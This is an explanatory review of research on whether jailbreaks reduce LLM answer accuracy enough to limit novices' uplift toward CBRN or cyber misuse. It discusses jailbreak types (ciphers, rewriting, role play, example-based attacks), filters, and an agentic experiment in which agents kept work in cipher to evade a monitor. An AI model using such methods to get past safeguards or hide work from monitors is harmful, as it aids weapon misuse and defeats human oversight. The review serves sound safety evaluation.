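# Does the accuracy cost of jailbreaking limit how much novices can gain from misusing AI?

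## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, including some whose answers could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. To prevent this, developers train the models to refuse such requests, and some also run separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others surround it with a story or misleading instructions.

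The answers that come back may be worse than the model's normal ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined the loss as a share of what the model could do before:

accuracy cost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

A model that normally gets 80% of a set of questions right, and 60% under a jailbreak, has an accuracy cost of 25%. The calculation excludes questions the model still refuses, rather than counting them as wrong. It is less clear why accuracy should fall. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that working through a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning about the question, but does not test this directly.

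Whether worse answers protect anyone depends on who reads them. Most of the worry about misuse concerns novices, people with little or no training in the relevant field, because experts could already do much of the work without AI. The usual measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, most often the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads its users.

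Researchers also define "novice" differently. For the biology part of their study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, required participants to have completed at least one college-level life sciences course and excluded anyone with a degree in the life sciences. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, counted anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, a group that ranged from philosophy graduates to engineers. The difference matters because a person with some scientific training may catch an error that a person with none would miss.

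### The four steps

A short form of the argument appears in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), in which the company that makes the Claude models explained its safeguards against weapons-related misuse. Jailbreaks that greatly reduce a model's capabilities, it wrote, "are unlikely to uplift a threat actor". Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Jailbreaking a model lowers the accuracy of its answers.
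2. Novices cannot detect the resulting errors.
3. Serious harm requires many steps to be right.
4. So novices gain little from a jailbroken model.

**Accuracy.** The first claim depends on how much accuracy a model loses under the best jailbreak that gets past the safeguards and that a novice could obtain. Averaging the loss over a large collection of jailbreaks is the wrong test, because an attacker would not use an average one. Consistent losses among jailbreaks that work against deployed models would support the claim, while a single obtainable jailbreak with almost no loss would be strong evidence against it. Zhu and colleagues report that the loss shrinks as models become more capable, and they advise developers not to rely on it. The claim also doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because someone who retrains such a model to stop refusing doesn't need a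 jailbreak.

**Detection.** The second claim is well supported if novices are as sure of a model's wrong answers as of its right ones, and follow both equally often. Zhang and colleagues found their participants overconfident, with or without AI. They also suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a determined user can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, while a wrong answer wastes the user's time. This remains a conjecture, since no group in their study received deliberately misleading answers.

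The claim could fail in several ways. Novices can put the same question to different models or check the answer against the internet, and 83% of the AI users in that study tried to verify what they were told. In computing, they can often run the code to see whether it works. Novices also don't have to spot an error when it first appears. A failed attempt also shows them that something is wrong, which may be enough if they can easily try again.

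How much a jailbreak's errors limit a novice also depends on the kind of error. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), jailbroken answers usually left out details that a model without active safeguards would have supplied. A novice may notice a gap in a set of instructions and ask about it, but a wrong quantity in instructions that look complete is much harder to spot. We can't tell which kind of error a jailbreak produces from an accuracy score that combines the two.

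Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks in computer security now accounts for both errors and users' difficulty spotting them. If a jailbreak yields many outputs of which only some work, and choosing among them takes expertise, it scores lower for capability gain because the attacker must still supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic reserves the highest score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. The argument applies only to people who cannot tell good output from bad.

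The argument also assumes that misuse takes many steps. The evidence for this is mostly expert judgment. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic described the processes it worries about as demanding in knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. It also says in its safeguards report that non-experts would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If so, even a modest error rate has many chances to do damage. But Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that a novice might quickly get a good plan from a model and carry it out without further help, and that its safeguards protect less well where a small amount of guidance is enough.

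Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, doubt that the barrier is high. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If serious harm can come from a short or forgiving sequence of steps, the third claim would be false even if every jailbreak made the model less accurate.

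Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that novices gain little, because uplift is measured against the internet and the accuracy loss is measured against the same model at its best. In a made-up example, novices score 10 out of 100 on a task with only the internet and 40 with an unrestricted model. If a jailbreak lowers the second score by a quarter, they still score 30, three times their score with the internet alone. The uplift would disappear only if the loss reached three quarters. The argument therefore requires a loss that is large relative to the uplift, and the loss that matters is in what the person achieves. A 25% loss of accuracy in the model's answers could lead to a much smaller loss for a user who checks them, or a much larger one on a task where a single mistake ruins everything.

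### Answering, being correct and being usable

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from failing to distinguish whether the model answers, whether the answer is correct, and whether the person can act on it.

Early work on jailbreaks mostly measured whether the model answered. Nikolić and colleagues measured correctness separately and found that jailbreaks with similar success at getting answers differed greatly in how many of those answers were right. Many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested damaged the model's accuracy and still failed to get past Anthropic's filters.

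Even a correct answer may not help a novice much. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so some of the information the models could provide did not reach the novices' final answers. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, specialists rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four weapons domains, but the plans that novices wrote with the model's help met the study's test for material uplift only in the radiological domain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than those with the internet alone, although similar models had outperformed experts on written tests.

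A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that bad answers from the models contributed to that last result, along with the novices' lack of practical skill. It reexamined the participants' notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 of 60 AI users as requesting the right materials, but 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempts. The models had often given bad advice without being jailbroken, and many novices had followed it. This is some of the better evidence that novices miss errors. It also shows that a model's ordinary mistakes can limit novices even before jailbreaking reduces its accuracy. That protection is temporary, because the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

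*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that uplift studies measure people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. Without the model-alone condition, researchers cannot tell whether a good result came from collaboration or from a person copying the model's output.

### Why most trials test the argument only indirectly

None of those conditions involves a jailbreak, and most uplift trials have not involved one either. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters turned off. Anthropic has also given participants a version of Claude without safeguards, which is a sensible choice for its purpose of estimating the most that the model could help. But participants with an unrestricted model don't lose any accuracy to a jailbreak, so these trials measure uplift as it would be if jailbreaking had no effect on accuracy.

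Such a trial can still provide indirect evidence about the argument. If novices gain nothing even from an unrestricted model, something other than the loss of accuracy is holding them back, and that loss is not needed as a protection. If they gain a great deal, a jailbreak could reduce that gain, but the trial doesn't measure how much would remain.

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used ordinary models with safeguards in place, but the study did not compare them with a group using unrestricted versions of the same models. It therefore cannot isolate how much accuracy is lost by getting round a safeguard. The paper's abstract also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. In fact, these participants gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which is weaker evidence than a report of little difficulty.

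A direct test would randomly assign novices to use a jailbroken model, an unrestricted version of the same model, or only the internet. The tasks should be harmless, so that participants can do them safely and researchers can score them against known answers. Nikolić and colleagues have already tested models on harmless tasks by making them refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, jailbreaking them, and checking their answers, and a trial would add human participants to this method. Software could apply the jailbreak automatically, so that skill at jailbreaking did not affect the scores, and participants would state their confidence in each answer. The argument predicts that novices with the jailbroken model would score about as low as the internet group but feel about as confident as the unrestricted group, and that the gap between the two AI groups would widen on longer tasks.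 One weakness is that accuracy losses on harmless questions may not match those on harmful ones.

An appendix to Anthropic's safeguards report describes a small trial that comes close to this design. Anthropic divided 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had the internet only, one had an unrestricted model, and one had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The unrestricted group did significantly better than both other groups, and Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group.

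That is what we would expect if the argument were right, and it deserves some weight, but the result is preliminary, and eight people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model. The report does not state that assignment was random. Technical problems delayed the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate, and it is hard to know whether this helped or hurt the participants overall. The published account does not show whether wrong answers misled them or whether the answers were just less detailed, so the trial does not test the claim about detection. The most important limitation is that the trial used only one jailbreak, and Anthropic itself warns against assuming that others would degrade the model as much. No larger trial of this design on harmless tasks appears to be public as of December 2026.

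## How was the accuracy cost first measured, and how large was it?

Before 2024, papers introducing a new jailbreak usually reported how often a model stopped refusing, and many put the figure near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, checked whether the answers were useful. One jailbreak they examined was a translation attack that earlier researchers had reported as working on OpenAI's GPT-4 43% of the time. The earlier paper had printed only the opening of an answer, which looked like the start of real instructions. When Souly and colleagues reran the attack, the full answers began similarly but never gave any usable information.

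To compare jailbreaks more systematically, they built a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method) from 313 requests that the major developers all prohibit. They chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do little harm. A language model scored each answer. A refusal got zero, and any other answer got the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it was.

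Of the 37 jailbreaks in the study, only two scored above 0.5 out of 1 on GPT-4o. An attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models tested. But the study used its grading model to pick the best answers, and a novice might not be able to tell which ones they were.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable, so they also tested them on questions that no model would refuse. In the first version of their paper, they applied ten jailbreaks to 168 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and gave them to GPT-4. GPT-4 got 78% right without a jailbreak and 35% under the most damaging one, even though the calculation left out replies that did not pick one of the options. That is an accuracy cost of 55%, which understates the damage because guessing among the four options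 would get about 25% right. The jailbreak removed 43 of the 53 points by which GPT-4 had beaten guessing. With so few questions, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not one this large.

They also tried jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model that its makers had retrained to answer harmful requests. Dolphin did not need a jailbreak, and adding one almost always made its answers worse. This was partly because Dolphin could not decode heavily disguised requests, so it scored near zero on them. But its answers also got moderately worse when a jailbreak only asked for an unusual format, which the model was clearly able to produce.

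*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reached a similar conclusion a few months later by looking at the answers themselves. It found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the model had produced false or meaningless content that graders counted as a success.

These tests showed how a jailbreak's wording affects a model's answers. They didn't measure how well a model answers after a jailbreak has overcome its training to refuse, because GPT-4 would have answered the exam questions without a jailbreak and Dolphin rarely refused anything.

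### A contrary result

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues made that comparison in *AgentHarm* (October 2024) and found almost no loss. They wrote 110 harmful agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps, and made several variants of each. The tasks covered 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and used simulated tools such as web search and email. To measure normal ability, they paired each task with a harmless one on the same topic. Most of the scoring used fixed checks, such as whether the model had used the right tools in the right order.

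A jailbreak cut the share of harmful tasks that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused from 85% to 17%. The jailbroken model scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% compared with 89.9%, an accuracy cost of about 6% if we treat the scores as accuracies.

This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the loss mainly for one jailbreak, which may reduce accuracy less than others do. They also describe their tasks as relatively easy. Each task needed between two and eight tools but little specialist knowledge, and most of the simulated tools returned error messages that gave the model a chance to correct itself. A model could get much worse at hard reasoning and still complete simple steps, such as sending an email to the right address.

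In their logs, GPT-4o also sometimes accepted a task and then carried out a milder version of it, such as writing a respectful message when the task called for an abusive one. Tests on harmless questions would probably miss this kind of loss, because a model has much less reason to comply only in part with a mathematics question. The loss resembles the missing details that Anthropic later reported in jailbroken answers about weapons.

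### Making harmless questions forbidden

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to know whether jailbroken answers were correct, and harmful questions presented two obstacles. Judging a dangerous answer takes expertise, and outside researchers usually have no unrestricted version of the same model to compare it with. Their solution was to take harmless questions that are easy to mark and get models to refuse those instead. The experiment went as follows:

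1. They chose questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, 1,000 school mathematics problems, and competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty.
2. They measured each model's base accuracy, before it had any reason to refuse. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 79.2% of the biology questions and 93.9% of the school mathematics right.
3. They made the model refuse questions on the topic.
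4. They applied eight jailbreaks, which covered most of the known types.
5. They marked the answers the model gave against the known ones.

They produced the refusals in three ways, in case the result depended on the method. One was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic, which made Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 99% of the school mathematics questions. Another was retraining the model on examples of refusals, which made it refuse about 95%.

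For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, the researchers relied on its existing safeguards. They reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking but kept the same arithmetic, and the model refused 93% of them. The odd subject matter alone might have confused the model, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could still solve in that form.

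An accuracy cost of 91% means that a jailbroken model keeps 9% of its base accuracy. A model that answered 93.9% of the questions correctly before the jailbreak would answer about 8% correctly after it (0.09 × 93.9%).

The calculation leaves out refused questions, so a jailbreak with a low accuracy cost isn't necessarily effective. Suppose a jailbreak gets answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and 160 of those answers are right. The jailbroken accuracy is 80%, although the attacker has correct answers to only 16% of the questions. Nikolić and colleagues left out refusals so that a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer would not look like one that makes the answers less accurate.

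### How much accuracy the models lost

When Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to refuse, the loss in accuracy ranged from about zero to 91%, depending on the jailbreak. The 91% loss occurred on school mathematics under a rewriting attack, in which a second language model rephrases the request. The largest loss in the study was 92%, also in mathematics. The loss reached 26% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure is probably the better guide to commercial products of the time because it involved a developer's own safeguards, but it comes from one model and one kind of question.

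The percentages for biology and mathematics are not directly comparable. Random guessing on the biology questions would still get about 25% right, so Llama 3.1 70B would have an accuracy cost of 68% if it fell to that level. Guesses at the mathematics problems would almost always be wrong, so the accuracy cost there can approach 100%.

Rewriting attacks might lower accuracy partly because they change the question, for example by dropping a number needed to solve it. To guard against this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in one of these attacks to keep the core information unchanged. That attack still caused one of the two largest accuracy losses on school mathematics, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the rewriting model, GPT-4o-mini, was small and may not have followed the instruction reliably.

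One of their examples illustrates the errors. The problem compares the earnings of two workers after 20 shipments and several raises, and the correct difference is 20 kilograms of cargo. The jailbroken model wrote out a detailed solution but misapplied some of the raises in a middle step and arrived at 7. A reader who could do the arithmetic would be able to find the mistake, but anyone else would see a complete solution with nothing obviously wrong with it.

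Nikolić and colleagues then looked for patterns in the size of the loss and found few. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict well how much it reduced accuracy. Souly and colleagues had found that the jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals tended to reduce accuracy the most. The results may differ partly because the two studies counted answers differently. Souly and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases of refusal, so a garbled reply would count as compliance, while Nikolić and colleagues required an answer in a set format.

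Model size made no clear difference either. Most jailbreaks reduced accuracy by similar amounts in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. These models all belong to one generation, so comparing them shows the effect of size but not of newer training methods. Zhu and colleagues later found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models.

Harder questions did not consistently lead to larger losses. On the hardest competition problems, the most damaging jailbreak cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 44.5% to less than 9%, a loss of more than 80%. But the two most damaging jailbreaks caused their largest losses on the school problems, which were the easiest. If this holds elsewhere, we can't assume that a jailbreak will reduce accuracy more on a dangerous question just because it is difficult.

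### Why the loss is not inherent

A loss of accuracy could be unavoidable for either of two reasons. Teaching a model to refuse might damage what it knows, in which case no jailbreak could recover the missing knowledge. Or overcoming a refusal might always disrupt the model's reasoning.

Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the models in the study still had the knowledge and that at least some methods could retrieve it. When Nikolić and colleagues added an instruction that cancelled the instruction to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B answered biology and mathematics questions as accurately as before. Retraining the model to answer again preserved most of its accuracy, as did an example-based jailbreak, which an ordinary user could in principle apply.

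The researchers also checked whether teaching the models to refuse one subject had made them worse at others. A smaller Llama model scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before it was taught to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% afterwards. So the losses came from the particular jailbreaks used, and a better jailbreak could avoid them.

However, a novice using a commercial chatbot could not use two of the jailbreaks that did not reduce accuracy. The cancelling instruction and the retraining, which Nikolić and colleagues included as baselines, both require control over the model or its standing instructions. The example-based jailbreak is more realistic, but in one of the set-ups it got Llama 3.1 70B to answer fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Even at the model's full accuracy of 79.2%, the attacker would have had correct answers to less than 16% of the full set. The questions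 it did answer may also have been easier than the rest.

The tests on Llama also covered only refusals, not the separate filters that some developers add. A jailbreak that has to get past both might need to distort the request more. By 2025, there was good evidence that a jailbreak need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that a novice could obtain one that worked reliably against a commercial model without reducing its accuracy.

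### What a grading model can miss

Nikolić and colleagues could mark answers automatically because they knew the right answers. Studies of harmful requests seldom do, and most ask another language model to judge the answers. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested how well language models do this. They wrote 50 pairs of questions and answers about crimes, based on real sources, then replaced the facts in the answers with fabrications in stages while keeping the malicious tone. Four models then graded the results, each using five sets of instructions from earlier research.

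When the answers contained no real information, 11 of the 20 graders, each a combination of model and instructions, still classed at least 90% of them as successful jailbreaks. The results depended heavily on the instructions, and one combination rejected every fabricated answer.

Graders following some of these instructions judge whether an answer is harmful or breaks a developer's rules, and a malicious answer full of invented facts may well do both. But it is a mistake to treat that verdict as evidence that the answer would help someone.

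Grading methods that measure usefulness do better, but they have a similar weakness. Souly and colleagues compared several methods with the median ratings of five hired labellers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, an earlier method that used GPT-4 overrated them by 0.21, and their own method was off by only 0.01. But their method rates how specific and convincing an answer is rather than whether it is correct, so a detailed answer with one wrong quantity could score highly. The grading model has instructions to consider errors, but it can only penalise those it recognises. The labellers had instructions to look up facts, which is feasible for questions that an internet user could answer in an hour but much less so for specialist ones.

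Souly and colleagues ranked rewriting attacks among the most effective jailbreaks, while Nikolić and colleagues found that one of these attacks caused the greatest loss of accuracy in mathematics. Both findings could be right, since the questions were different. But a score based on how convincing an answer seems would not reveal the kind of loss that Nikolić and colleagues measured.

Yan and colleagues also tested the same four models' knowledge of crime without any jailbreak, using multiple-choice questions on drugs, weapons and fraud. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time. The models answered only about half of the questions correctly all three times, but more than 80% correctly at least once. An attacker who asked repeatedly would often see the right answer, but would still have to recognise it. Because the models were poor at telling real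 criminal knowledge from fabrications, Yan and colleagues argue that attackers could not rely on them to check or improve a jailbroken answer. All four models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

Grading is still a problem with newer models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and concluded that the lack of question-specific grading criteria had produced misleading results. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer, but notes that writing references by hand is slow and that models tend to refuse to write them. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models, so that researchers can measure the accuracy cost on harmful tasks with checkable answers, such as those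 in computer security.

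## Do the most capable models still lose accuracy when jailbroken?

Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later models are much more capable. The best evidence on whether jailbreaks still make models' answers less accurate comes from Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who in May 2026 reported the effects of 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models. The least capable, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its "maximum thinking" setting, which makes it reason at length before answering.

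Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the request with a cipher, and the other nine used approaches such as role play and planted instructions. Most came from people experienced in attacking Anthropic's safeguards. Some of these people had reported them through its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, and others were expert testers, including staff of the British and American government AI institutes. The rest came from academic papers.

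The questions were harmless and came from five multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. WMDP Bio, which also supplied the biology questions for the 2025 study, mostly tests factual knowledge related to biosecurity. The other three cover virology (VCT), laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA), and multi-step problems in copying and combining pieces of DNA (CloningScenarios).

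The researchers tested each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak with ten prompting styles, such as asking for an immediate answer or asking the model to criticise its own reasoning first. They kept the highest of the ten scores, and calculated the normal score in the same way without a jailbreak. Each score is the share of all questions that the model got right, so refusals and garbled replies counted as wrong. The table gives the results for the two ends of the range, with each jailbroken score averaged over all the jailbreaks.

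| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Accuracy cost | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
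| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |

The models in between fit the trend. The average loss over the five benchmarks was about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5, and 11% for Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking.

The 7.7% average doesn't represent the loss on any single benchmark well. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost no accuracy on ProtocolQA and about a quarter of its accuracy on CloningScenarios. Without CloningScenarios, its average loss would be 3.5%.

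CloningScenarios also appears to have only 33 questions, since all of the normal scores on it are multiples of one thirty-third. The drop from 97.0% to 73.2% would then be about eight questions. The jailbroken score is an average over many runs, but the normal score is a single result, the best of ten. If the model had got 30 questions right without a jailbreak instead of 32, the loss would have been 19%. The loss on this benchmark is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

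The average also includes many jailbreaks that did not get past Anthropic's filters. The strongest attack in the study, which the researchers associate with well-resourced adversaries, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by about 2%. This is strong evidence that a jailbreak can get past modern safeguards without making the answers much worse, though a novice might not be able to obtain such an attack.

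The accuracy loss is measured against the same model without a jailbreak, but an attacker can also choose between models. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on every benchmark when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak tended to lower a model's score to about the normal score of a model one or two steps below it. So even when the loss is large, the attacker still has roughly the equivalent of an older model, and the protection lasts only until a better model comes out.

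### How much of a jailbroken score is guessing?

With four options per question, random guessing would score 25% on WMDP Bio. To see how much real ability a jailbreak removes, we can measure the loss against the part of the score that guessing cannot explain:

loss above chance = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ (normal accuracy − 25%)

Haiku 4.5's accuracy on WMDP Bio fell from 82.2% to 55.1% when it was jailbroken, a relative loss of 33%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model lost 47% of its accuracy above chance (27.1 ÷ 57.2). On GPQA Diamond, which also has four options, it lost 64% of its accuracy above chance.

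The correction changes the results much less for the most capable model. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 3% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP Bio and 8% on GPQA Diamond. The uncorrected figures therefore understate both how badly jailbreaks damaged the weaker model and how much that damage shrank as models improved.

Even 25% is probably too low a floor for WMDP Bio. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three open-weight models the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right option for 405 questions, nearly a third of the total. They could do this partly because the options contain clues to the answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP Bio questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct when they appeared.

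Some of the ten prompting styles disguised the question but listed the options in plain text, so a model that could not read the question could still have picked a likely-looking option. Haiku 4.5's jailbroken score of 55.1% is about what the three models in *Deep Ignorance* scored without seeing any questions.

The true loss for Haiku 4.5 is probably well above 33%, but the results do not show that jailbreaks removed everything it knew about the subject. Its score is an average over jailbreaks that barely affected it and others it could not decode. Models may also use real knowledge of biology when they choose among options without seeing the question, for instance by ruling out statements they recognise as false.

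People who want help with a real task don't usually have four options to offer the model. *Deep Ignorance* tested Llama 3.1 8B without listing the options, using only the questions that suited this format, and the model scored 46%, compared with 72% on the full multiple-choice test. So the scores in the table probably overstate how often a user would get a correct answer, with or without a jailbreak. We can't tell from them whether a jailbreak would reduce accuracy more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

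### Who picks the best prompting style?

Zhu and colleagues used the correct answers to identify which of the ten styles worked best, so that they wouldn't underestimate what a determined attacker could get from a model. That is a sensible aim for a developer assessing risk. But a novice wouldn't have the correct answers, and so would have to choose a style without knowing which one gave the most accurate answers.

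No style was the best in more than about 20% of the 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak. With most of the jailbreaks, using one style throughout would have lowered the jailbroken score by several percentage points.

We can't add those points to the accuracy cost, because the researchers also used the best of ten styles for the normal scores. A novice who chose a bad style would lose accuracy with an unrestricted model too. The accuracy cost for novices would be higher than the published figures only if the choice of style matters more under a jailbreak. That seems likely for ciphers, since only some styles help a model decode the question, but the paper does not report an accuracy cost calculated without the answer key.

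Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that jailbroken GPT-4o averaged 70.7% on their harmful agentic tasks, and 83.7% when they counted only the best of five attempts at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 65.1% to 79.7%. Some of the improvement came from avoiding refusals, but a user would have to know which attempt was best to get the rest.

### Why reasoning suffers more than recall

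Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that required more reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' normal scores when they answered immediately with their scores when they reasoned first. Reasoning added only about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests factual recall. It added about 7 points on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

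For Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking, the loss in accuracy above chance was 8% on WMDP Bio and 25% on GPQA Diamond, so guessing does not explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

The researchers suggest that complicated jailbreaks use up capacity needed for reasoning, which would explain this result but is untested. Small mistakes at one step would then carry over into the next and accumulate. A recall question would be less vulnerable because it needs only one fact, so once the model has worked out what the question is, it has few steps left to get wrong. The paper also mentions earlier research in which models translated a cipher accurately but reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in it. On that account, the main difficulty would be working in the disguised form rather than reading the question.

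The pattern is also less regular than the comparison of two benchmarks suggests. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lost more accuracy on benchmarks that needed more reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). For Haiku 4.5 the correlation was only 0.30, probably because it often failed to decode the question, so the type of question hardly mattered. The scores in the table imply a correlation of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which lost only 5.5% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that depends most on reasoning. Five benchmarks are too few for any of these correlations to be reliable, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive.

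Length is another possible explanation. Among both ciphers and other kinds of jailbreak, models lost more accuracy when the jailbreak added more text to the question. CloningScenarios questions are already long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to them. On the other benchmarks it added between about 1,300 and 2,200. So the large loss on CloningScenarios could be due to the amount of text the model had to process, the amount of reasoning, or both.

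### Agentic tasks

The largest losses for a capable model came in a preliminary experiment on agentic tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave an unrestricted version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark. The model had to use tools, hand parts of the work to other AI agents, and combine the results into a final answer. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, which left it at about 35%. The same model had lost 8% to 15% on the single questions.

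If this result holds up, jailbreaking still substantially reduces accuracy on the kind of work that would help a novice most, in which the model carries out a project instead of answering questions about it. But the researchers give two reasons for caution.

One is that the agents only partly followed their instructions. The researchers assumed that a separate system would monitor the agents and block any harmful work it could read, so they told the agents to keep all their work in cipher. Depending on the cipher, between about a quarter and three quarters of the agents' steps were in plain language, which a real monitor would have flagged. The 40% figure therefore partly reflects attacks that would have failed.

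The other is that the researchers had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might find a way to adapt them that preserves more of the model's ability. Losses ranged from 1.7% under one jailbreak to 75.6% under another, but were at least 10% under each of the other eight. With only 30 tasks for each jailbreak, the individual figures are imprecise.

The result also depends on the assumption that someone is monitoring the agent. When the researchers used the jailbreaks without adapting them, the agent decoded the request once and did everything else in plain language. If nobody were monitoring the agent, an attacker could let it work that way and would probably lose less accuracy.

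This may help explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues found almost no loss on their easier agentic tasks in 2024. Their jailbreak did not use a cipher, and their agents worked in plain language throughout. The two results are compatible if most of the loss comes from doing difficult work in disguised language.

### Why did the 2025 study find no benefit from larger models?

The trend in the Claude models conflicts with Nikolić and colleagues' earlier finding that model size had no clear effect. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

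On WMDP biology questions, the Llama models all scored at or below the bottom of the range that Zhu and colleagues later tested. The largest Llama model normally got 82.8% right, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study. Accuracy losses may stay high until models reach roughly that level and decline only afterwards. However, scores on one benchmark are a rough guide to ability, and the two studies used different prompts.

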